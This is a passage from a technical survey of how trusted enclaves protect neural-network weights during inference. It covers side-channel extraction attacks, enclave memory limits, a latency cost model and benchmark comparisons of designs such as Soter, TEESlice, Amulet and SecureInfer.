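No choice of grouping protects against a stolen attestation key. An owner who has one can impersonate a genuine enclave. If the provider releases the model's decryption key after attestation, as in Soter, the owner receives that key and can decrypt every layer the enclave was supposed to protect.

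Preventing the attack requires either better memory encryption, with fresh randomness for each write and checks for tampering and replay, or physical control of the machine, which a provider lacks when its customers own the hardware. The probe doesn't transfer directly to phones, where the memory is usually soldered in place, but its low cost weakens the argument that physical attacks on enclaves take too much effort.

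### Measuring power consumption

Power analysis is another physical attack, and a larger grouping should help against it. The attacker guesses a weight, predicts how the device's power consumption would vary across many inputs, and keeps the guess that best fits the measurements. The attack usually targets the running sum inside a linear layer, so constant-time activation functions don't prevent it.

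Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, found that extracting a complete network this way is harder than earlier work suggested. They simulated an attacker with perfect, noise-free measurements and counted the recordings, or traces, needed for a copy about as accurate as the original:

| Target | Traces needed without noise |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network with 8 layers | 5,000 |
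| VGG-11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, counted as 21 layers | More than 200,000 |

Recovering an AES encryption key in the same setting took fewer than ten traces, but with realistic noise, extracting even the first layer of a network took more than ten million.

Floating-point rounding is one reason some weights are hard to recover. Between 8 and 16, 16-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0078 apart, so adding 0.001 or 0.003 to a running sum of 8 leaves it at 8. If the input is 1, the attacker can't use that sum to distinguish a weight of 0.001 from one of 0.003. Weights in deeper layers are even harder to recover because activations there tend to vary less between inputs, which gives the attacker less to compare.

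The number of traces needed grew exponentially with depth, while the total number of weights had little effect. To predict a layer's power consumption, the attacker must know its inputs, and errors in earlier layers make the attacker's estimates of those inputs less accurate. Wherever a split sends a true activation across the boundary, the attacker can start again from exact values. Several small groupings would therefore be easier to attack than one deep grouping with the same layers. This is an inference from Qaiss and colleagues' results on depth, because they studied complete networks.

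## What each grouping costs in enclave memory and speed

An enclave that holds more layers must store more weights and do more arithmetic. In image networks this usually makes inference much slower, because enclaves calculate so slowly that the extra arithmetic takes far longer than the few avoided transfers would have. In language models, the effect on speed depends on whether the model is reading a prompt or generating text. Some splits are slower than running the whole model inside the enclave.

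### A simple cost model

The time for one inference is roughly

T = sE + G + nc + B/r + P

- **sE** is the enclave's computing time. E is how long the GPU would take for the same work, and s is how many times slower the enclave is.
- **G** is the GPU's computing time.
- **nc** is the number of crossings times the fixed cost of each.
- **B/r** is the number of bytes moved divided by the transfer rate.
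- **P** is the time spent on paging, which means swapping data in and out of an enclave that is too small to hold it all.

The formula assumes that the enclave and the GPU take turns. A system that keeps both busy at once can be faster.

In *FlexGE*, Wu, Machiry and colleagues timed the image network VGG16 on a desktop machine. The GPU processed 91.54 images per second, while an SGX enclave running the whole network processed 1.52. That is 11 ms and 658 ms per image, so the ratio s is about 60.

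If the enclave runs only the non-linear steps, which take about 1.5% of VGG16's processor time according to Tramèr and Boneh, it needs about 10 ms and the GPU needs about 11 ms. Exchanging about 86 MB between them takes another 9 ms at an assumed 10 GB per second. The total is 30 ms, nearly three times the GPU's 11 ms, before any fixed overhead, masking or checks.

VGG16's last convolution does 3% of the arithmetic, and running it in the enclave too would add 20 ms. This would avoid two crossings and 0.8 MB of traffic, which would take less than 0.1 ms to move. The grouping improves security but makes the network considerably slower.

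### How much memory an enclave has

The limits vary enormously between types of enclave:

| Enclave | Protected memory |
|---|---|
| First version of SGX, on desktop and laptop chips | 128 MB |
| SGX on Intel server chips since 2021 | Up to 512 GB per processor, depending on the model |
| TrustZone on a Raspberry Pi 3B | About 30 MB by default |
| Confidential virtual machine (Intel TDX or AMD SEV) | Up to terabytes |

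The 128 MB limit on SGX enclave memory shaped most designs in this field, and *MazeNet* (Shanker, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) still worked within it. Intel has since dropped SGX from its desktop and laptop processors, so the limit now applies mainly to older machines. The terabyte figure comes from *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). Confidential virtual machines run on server processors, which few customers have at home.

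The Raspberry Pi's enclave memory size is set in software, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) raised it to as much as 250 MB in *Benchmarking the Overhead of Running Neural Networks in OP-TEE*. OP-TEE is an open-source operating system for TrustZone enclaves. Training a tiny three-layer network on the device took 10–14% longer inside the enclave than outside it.

Keeping only one or two layers in the enclave at a time and storing the rest encrypted outside made training more than 30 times slower in the worst case. Part of the delay came from a flaw in the experiment's code, which swapped layers unnecessarily. Training also has to write changed weights back to storage, which took much longer than reading them. Inference only reads weights, so it should slow down less. The swapping didn't reduce peak memory use, because the enclave needed an extra buffer for each layer it moved.

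SGX handles paging automatically, but this is also slow. The system encrypts the pages it moves out of the enclave, then decrypts and checks them when the enclave needs them again.

### How much memory a grouping needs

A 3×3 convolution with 512 channels in and out has 3 × 3 × 512 × 512 = 2.36 million weights. At 32 bits (4 bytes) each, they take 9.4 MB. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table, which leave out working space:

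| Enclosed part | Precision | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function for one token, 11,008 values | 16 bits | 22 KB buffer |
| One convolution, 512 channels in and out | 32 bits | 9.4 MB |
| All 13 convolutions in VGG16 | 32 bits | 59 MB |
| VGG16's first fully connected layer | 32 bits | 411 MB |
| One gated feed-forward block, 4,096 × 11,008 | 16 bits | 270 MB |
| One full transformer block of LLaMA-2 7B | 16 bits | 405 MB |
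| All 32 feed-forward blocks of LLaMA-2 7B | 16 bits | 8.7 GB |

An activation function needs only a small buffer because the enclave can process a large tensor in pieces. Any pads need separate storage.

The gated block is too large for the first version of SGX at 16 bits per weight, but at 4 bits it would take about 68 MB and fit. However, the model uses all 32 blocks for every token, so an enclave that can hold only one would have to reload the others each time. Avoiding those reloads requires enough enclave memory for all the enclosed groups together.

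The memory a layer needs is a poor predictor of how long it takes to run. VGG16's second convolution has only 0.15 MB of weights but accounts for 12% of the network's arithmetic, because it applies them at 50,176 positions in the image. The first fully connected layer needs 411 MB and accounts for 0.7% of the arithmetic. A small enclave can store the early convolutions, but they are among the slowest layers to run there.

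Intermediate results also take up enclave memory. Shanker and colleagues found that their enclaves started paging when processing more than eight images at once, even though the weights fit in memory.

### Scattered layers and consecutive layers

For the same amount of enclosed work, a few long groups need fewer crossings than many short ones. Shen and colleagues measured this by comparing Soter, which encloses layers at random, with AegisDNN, which packs consecutive layers into blocks. AegisDNN's code wasn't public, so they wrote their own version. Times are in milliseconds:

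| Model | System | Enclave | GPU | Crossings | Checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Soter | 25.4 | 14.2 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 45.0 |
| VGG19 | AegisDNN | 22.9 | 20.0 | 0.9 | None | 43.7 |
| ResNet152 | Soter | 92.2 | 34.0 | 26.0 | 14.8 | 153.9 |
| ResNet152 | AegisDNN | 88.1 | 52.3 | 7.1 | None | 146.6 |
| Transformer | Soter | 439.5 | 204.9 | 41.5 | 73.8 | 759.7 |
| Transformer | AegisDNN | 404.9 | 198.6 | 29.6 | None | 633.1 |

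The enclave takes more than half of Soter's time in every row, even though Soter sends about 80% of the eligible operators to the GPU. Crossings hardly matter for VGG19, a simple chain with few layers, but they matter more for ResNet152 and the transformer, which have many more operators and more complicated connections.

The 26.0 ms printed for Soter's crossings on ResNet152 may be a misprint. Soter's four parts add up to 166.9 ms, 13 ms more than the printed total. If the total is right and the crossing time is wrong, the crossings took about 13 ms, still nearly twice as long as AegisDNN's.

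Shen and colleagues also varied the share of operators that Soter sends to the GPU. Sending 20% could be slower than sending 10%, which they attribute to fragmentation. A rough calculation supports this. If a chain has N operators and each goes to the GPU with probability θ, a new run of GPU operators starts wherever a GPU operator follows an enclosed one. That happens about Nθ(1 − θ) times. VGG19 has 41 eligible operators, so the expected number of runs is:

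| Share sent to the GPU | Separate runs on the GPU |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4 |
| 20% | 7 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 80% | 7 |

Each run of consecutive operators on the GPU needs a crossing in each direction. Moving another tenth of the operators to the GPU, from 10% to 20%, nearly doubles the crossings. Above 50%, neighbouring runs start to merge, so moving more operators to the GPU reduces the crossings. The number of runs can't fully explain the differences in speed, because operators vary greatly in size and Soter picks them at random. With only ten trials per setting, an unlucky choice of operators could also have slowed some trials.

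### How much data crosses

Shanker and colleagues calculated how much data crosses the boundary for one image when the GPU runs only the linear layers:

| Network | Enclave to GPU | GPU to enclave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 34.8 MB | 51.7 MB | 86.5 MB |
| ResNet50 | 38.7 MB | 40.4 MB | 79.1 MB |
| DenseNet201 | 91.4 MB | 30.0 MB | 121.4 MB |

VGG16's enclave sends less than it receives because pooling shrinks the image before the next convolution. DenseNet201's enclave sends more than it receives. Many of the network's layers take the outputs of several earlier layers as input, so the enclave sends the same values repeatedly.

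MazeNet puts long runs of layers outside the enclave, including their activation functions. It hides the real weights among decoys, but its evaluation doesn't include a test of this disguise against an attacker who has a related public model. The VGG16 version keeps only three single layers in the enclave, separated by two long runs outside it, and moves about 10 MB per image.

MazeNet reduced VGG16's delay from 3 seconds, with the whole network in an enclave, to 0.6 seconds. It did not speed up ResNet50 or DenseNet201, because those networks have less arithmetic to accelerate and MazeNet spent more time on transfers and digital signatures. The decoys also multiplied the amount of arithmetic by five to eight.

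These timings don't show how fast MazeNet would run on a customer's device, because the untrusted part ran on a 36-core server processor instead of a GPU, and the three enclosed layers ran on three other machines. The whole-model baseline ran on one desktop processor, so some of the speedup came from extra hardware.

### Reducing the enclave's work

The tenfold saving that Li and colleagues claim for TEESlice is in enclave arithmetic, not running time. Over their 20 test cases, the private layers accounted for an average of 3.44% of the total arithmetic, compared with 46% to 97% for older designs set to give the same protection.

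Wu and colleagues ran TEESlice's code on their desktop machine and measured the speed directly. The ranges cover four datasets:

| Original network | Whole network in enclave | TEESlice | Unprotected GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6.5 images per second | 38–80 | 474 |
| ResNet18 | 7.6 images per second | 41–61 | 266 |
| VGG16 | 1.5 images per second | 39–69 | 92 |

The ResNet18 row is the fairest comparison, because TEESlice builds all its models on ResNet18. In that row, TEESlice was 5 to 8 times as fast as the full enclave and 4.4 to 6.5 times slower than the GPU. TEESlice looks better in the VGG16 row partly because it replaces VGG16 with a smaller network.

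TEESlice's private layers took 4.38% of the arithmetic for ResNet18, and the enclave was 35 times slower than the GPU. The cost model predicts that running those layers in the enclave would, by itself, make inference roughly 2.5 times slower than running everything on the GPU. The rest of the measured slowdown presumably comes from transfers, masks and activation functions. The GPU in this test dates from 2014, and a newer one would make the enclave relatively slower.

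Wu and colleagues' FlexGE system lets a designer choose which layers to put in the enclave and how to protect the link to the GPU. It ran about as fast as TEESlice, spending 65% of its time in the enclave, 32% on transfers and 3% on the GPU. A faster GPU would therefore save little time, but a faster link could save up to 32%.

Amulet avoids most of the crossings. Mao and colleagues measured its delay at 2.8 to 4.8 times that of an unprotected GPU, on a laptop with the first version of SGX. For comparison, they quote a 14-fold slowdown for Slalom on ResNet18. Amulet's slowdown stayed at about 2.9 times across four sizes of GPT-2 because larger models don't need more crossings.

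Amulet needs more storage outside the enclave because it turns each activation function into several large matrices. The ResNet models grew by 27% to 204%.

It also has to prepare new masks for every inference, which took 0.006 seconds for ResNet18 and 0.72 seconds for the smallest GPT-2. Mao and colleagues treat this as work for idle periods and count it separately from the delay. A device that generates text continuously has no idle periods, so preparing the masks could become the bottleneck.

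### Reading a prompt and generating text

For a language model, the enclave's slowdown, s, depends on whether the model is reading a prompt or generating text. When the model reads a prompt, it processes many tokens together and uses each weight many times, so its speed depends mainly on how fast the hardware does arithmetic. When it generates text for one user, it reads all its weights from memory for each new token, so memory speed matters more.

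Chen and colleagues report that NVIDIA's H20 GPU can do over 145 trillion operations per second at peak, about 120 times as many as a modern server processor. Its peak memory bandwidth is 4 TB per second, only eight times the processor's 500 GB per second.

These figures allow an estimate for an enclave that holds all 32 feed-forward blocks of LLaMA-2 7B:

| Task | Server processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|
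| Generate one token (read 8.7 GB) | 17 ms | 2 ms |
| Read a 300-token prompt (2.6 trillion operations) | 2.2 s | 0.02 s |

Keeping the feed-forward linear layers in the enclave also reduces the number of visits to it. If the enclave holds only the non-linear steps, each transformer block needs four visits: one for softmax, one for the activation function, and two for the residual additions and normalisation. A model with 32 blocks therefore needs 128 visits per token. Nayan and colleagues measured 0.2 to 0.3 ms to move one tensor from the GPU to the processor, so these visits would take at least 26 to 38 ms per token. Moving the feed-forward linear layers into the enclave reduces this to two visits per block and saves 13 to 19 ms per token.

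That saving roughly equals the 17 ms the server processor needs to read the weights, so the larger grouping might slow text generation very little on that server, although it would add seconds to reading a prompt. A desktop processor that reads 90 GB per second would need almost 100 ms per token, and the grouping would clearly add more time than it saved. All of these estimates use peak speeds and leave out masks and memory encryption.

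### Attention traffic

Separating softmax from the attention products requires large data transfers between the GPU and the enclave when prompts are long. Attention computes one score per pair of tokens, so a 6,000-token prompt has 36 million scores per head. LLaMA3-8B has 32 heads in each block, so at 16 bits a block's scores take 2.3 GB, while its input takes 49 MB. If the GPU multiplies queries by keys and the enclave computes softmax, a simple implementation sends 2.3 GB in each direction for every block. Leaving out each token's scores for later tokens, which a language model ignores, would cut this by about half.

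Chen and colleagues tested this split with four language models on a server with Intel TDX. They compared it with running the whole model in the confidential virtual machine and with their own system, VeriAttn. In VeriAttn, the GPU does most of the attention work, including the exponentials in softmax, and the virtual machine checks the results. The checks were 11 to 20 times faster than repeating the computation. VeriAttn protects against tampering but doesn't hide the weights.

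| Test | VeriAttn's speedup over the split | VeriAttn's speedup over the whole model in the virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token, 6,000-token prompt | 2.60–3.38 times | 3.14–5.19 times |
| Attention alone, same prompt | 4.19–4.62 times | 3.05–3.49 times |
| Time per token, 10,000-token output | 3.86–5.42 times | 2.21–3.15 times |

The ranges in the last two rows don't overlap, so all four models ran slower when split than when run entirely in the enclave. Using this split for long outputs would expose data to the GPU and also reduce speed.

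The split performed poorly in the test of long outputs. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Chen and colleagues let the GPU store them for only 2,000 tokens, so the split had to move the rest across the boundary repeatedly. A GPU with enough free memory would avoid much of that traffic.

Splitting can still save time with short prompts. *SpliTEE*, which protects prompts but not weights, tested two models with three to four billion weights each on Intel TDX, using prompts of about 100 tokens. The split was nearly twice as fast as running the whole model in the virtual machine. It kept attention and the narrowing feed-forward layer in the virtual machine, so the attention scores never left it.

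A designer can also keep the attention products and softmax together, either in the enclave or on the GPU. Putting them on the GPU is faster but reveals the queries, keys and values, which are the outputs of layers with weights.

### SecureInfer's speed and energy use

Nayan and colleagues timed SecureInfer with a 300-token input:

| Where the model ran | Tokens per second | Time to first token |
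|---|---|---|
| GPU only | 17.40 | 57 ms |
| SecureInfer | 8.44 | 123 ms |
| Processor without an enclave | 2.23 | 469 ms |
| Enclave only | 1.81 | 564 ms |

SecureInfer was 4.7 times as fast as the full enclave and about half as fast as the GPU. But the tested model had only four transformer blocks, while LLaMA-2 7B has 32. If the time grew in proportion to depth, SecureInfer would produce about one token per second with 32 blocks.

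Later tokens took almost as long as the first in every row. This suggests that the software reprocessed the whole text for each token, which a practical system would avoid.

The enclave figures are also uncertain. The paper lists an Intel Core i9-14900KF as the processor, but Intel had removed SGX from its desktop chips before that generation. The enclave may therefore have been simulated in software, in which case the figures would leave out the slowdown from encrypting memory.

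With the four-block model, SecureInfer used 1.8 times as much energy per token as the GPU alone. Its average power, about 93 watts, was almost the same as the GPU's, so the extra energy came from the longer running time.

### Running everything in confidential hardware

A GPU with its own enclave avoids nearly all of this overhead. *From Models to Services* reports an overhead of less than 7% for most queries on NVIDIA's Hopper chips, far lower than for any of the splits measured here.

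The main obstacle is the hardware. Wu and colleagues put the price of a Hopper H100 at about $25,000 in February 2025, and that of a GeForce RTX 4090, which lacks the H100's protection, at under $1,600. A company can choose an H100 for its own data centre but can't expect its customers to own one.

A confidential virtual machine without a protected GPU has enough memory for a whole language model but computes slowly. It took nearly twice as long as SpliTEE with short prompts, but it was faster than the plain split in Chen and colleagues' test of long outputs. If a customer's machine supports confidential virtual machines, the designer should time the whole model inside one before building a split.

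### The groupings compared

The results in this table come from different machines and models, so only rows with the same source are comparable. The Slalom row is an exception, because Mao and colleagues quote that figure and don't say they measured it on their own laptop.

| What the enclave holds | Enclave memory | Crossings per inference | Speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear steps (Slalom) | Buffer and pads | Two per linear layer | 14 times slower than GPU, ResNet18 | Mao and colleagues |
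| Masks for the input and output (Amulet) | Masks and their corrections | Two | 2.8–4.8 times slower than GPU | Mao and colleagues |
| Private slices and non-linear steps (TEESlice) | Slices, buffer and pads | Two per public linear layer | 4.4–6.5 times slower than GPU, ResNet18 | Wu and colleagues |
| Whole model in SGX | All weights | Two | 35–73 times slower than GPU | Wu and colleagues |
| Random 20% of layers (Soter) | Weights of those layers | Two per run of GPU layers | 45.0 ms, VGG19 | Shen and colleagues |
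| Blocks of consecutive layers (AegisDNN) | Weights of those layers | Two per run, with fewer runs | 43.7 ms, VGG19 | Shen and colleagues |
| Three single layers (MazeNet) | One layer per enclave | Four between groups | 0.6 s, against 3 s for whole VGG16 in SGX | Shanker and colleagues |
| Attention and feed-forward weights (SecureInfer) | Most of the weights | Several per block | 2.1 times slower than GPU, four-block model | Nayan and colleagues |
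| Attention, non-linear steps and narrowing layers (SpliTEE) | Narrowing layers' weights and stored noise | Several per block | Nearly twice as fast as whole model in TDX | *SpliTEE* |
| Whole model on a confidential GPU | All weights, in GPU memory | None between layers | Less than 7% overhead for most queries | *From Models to Services* |
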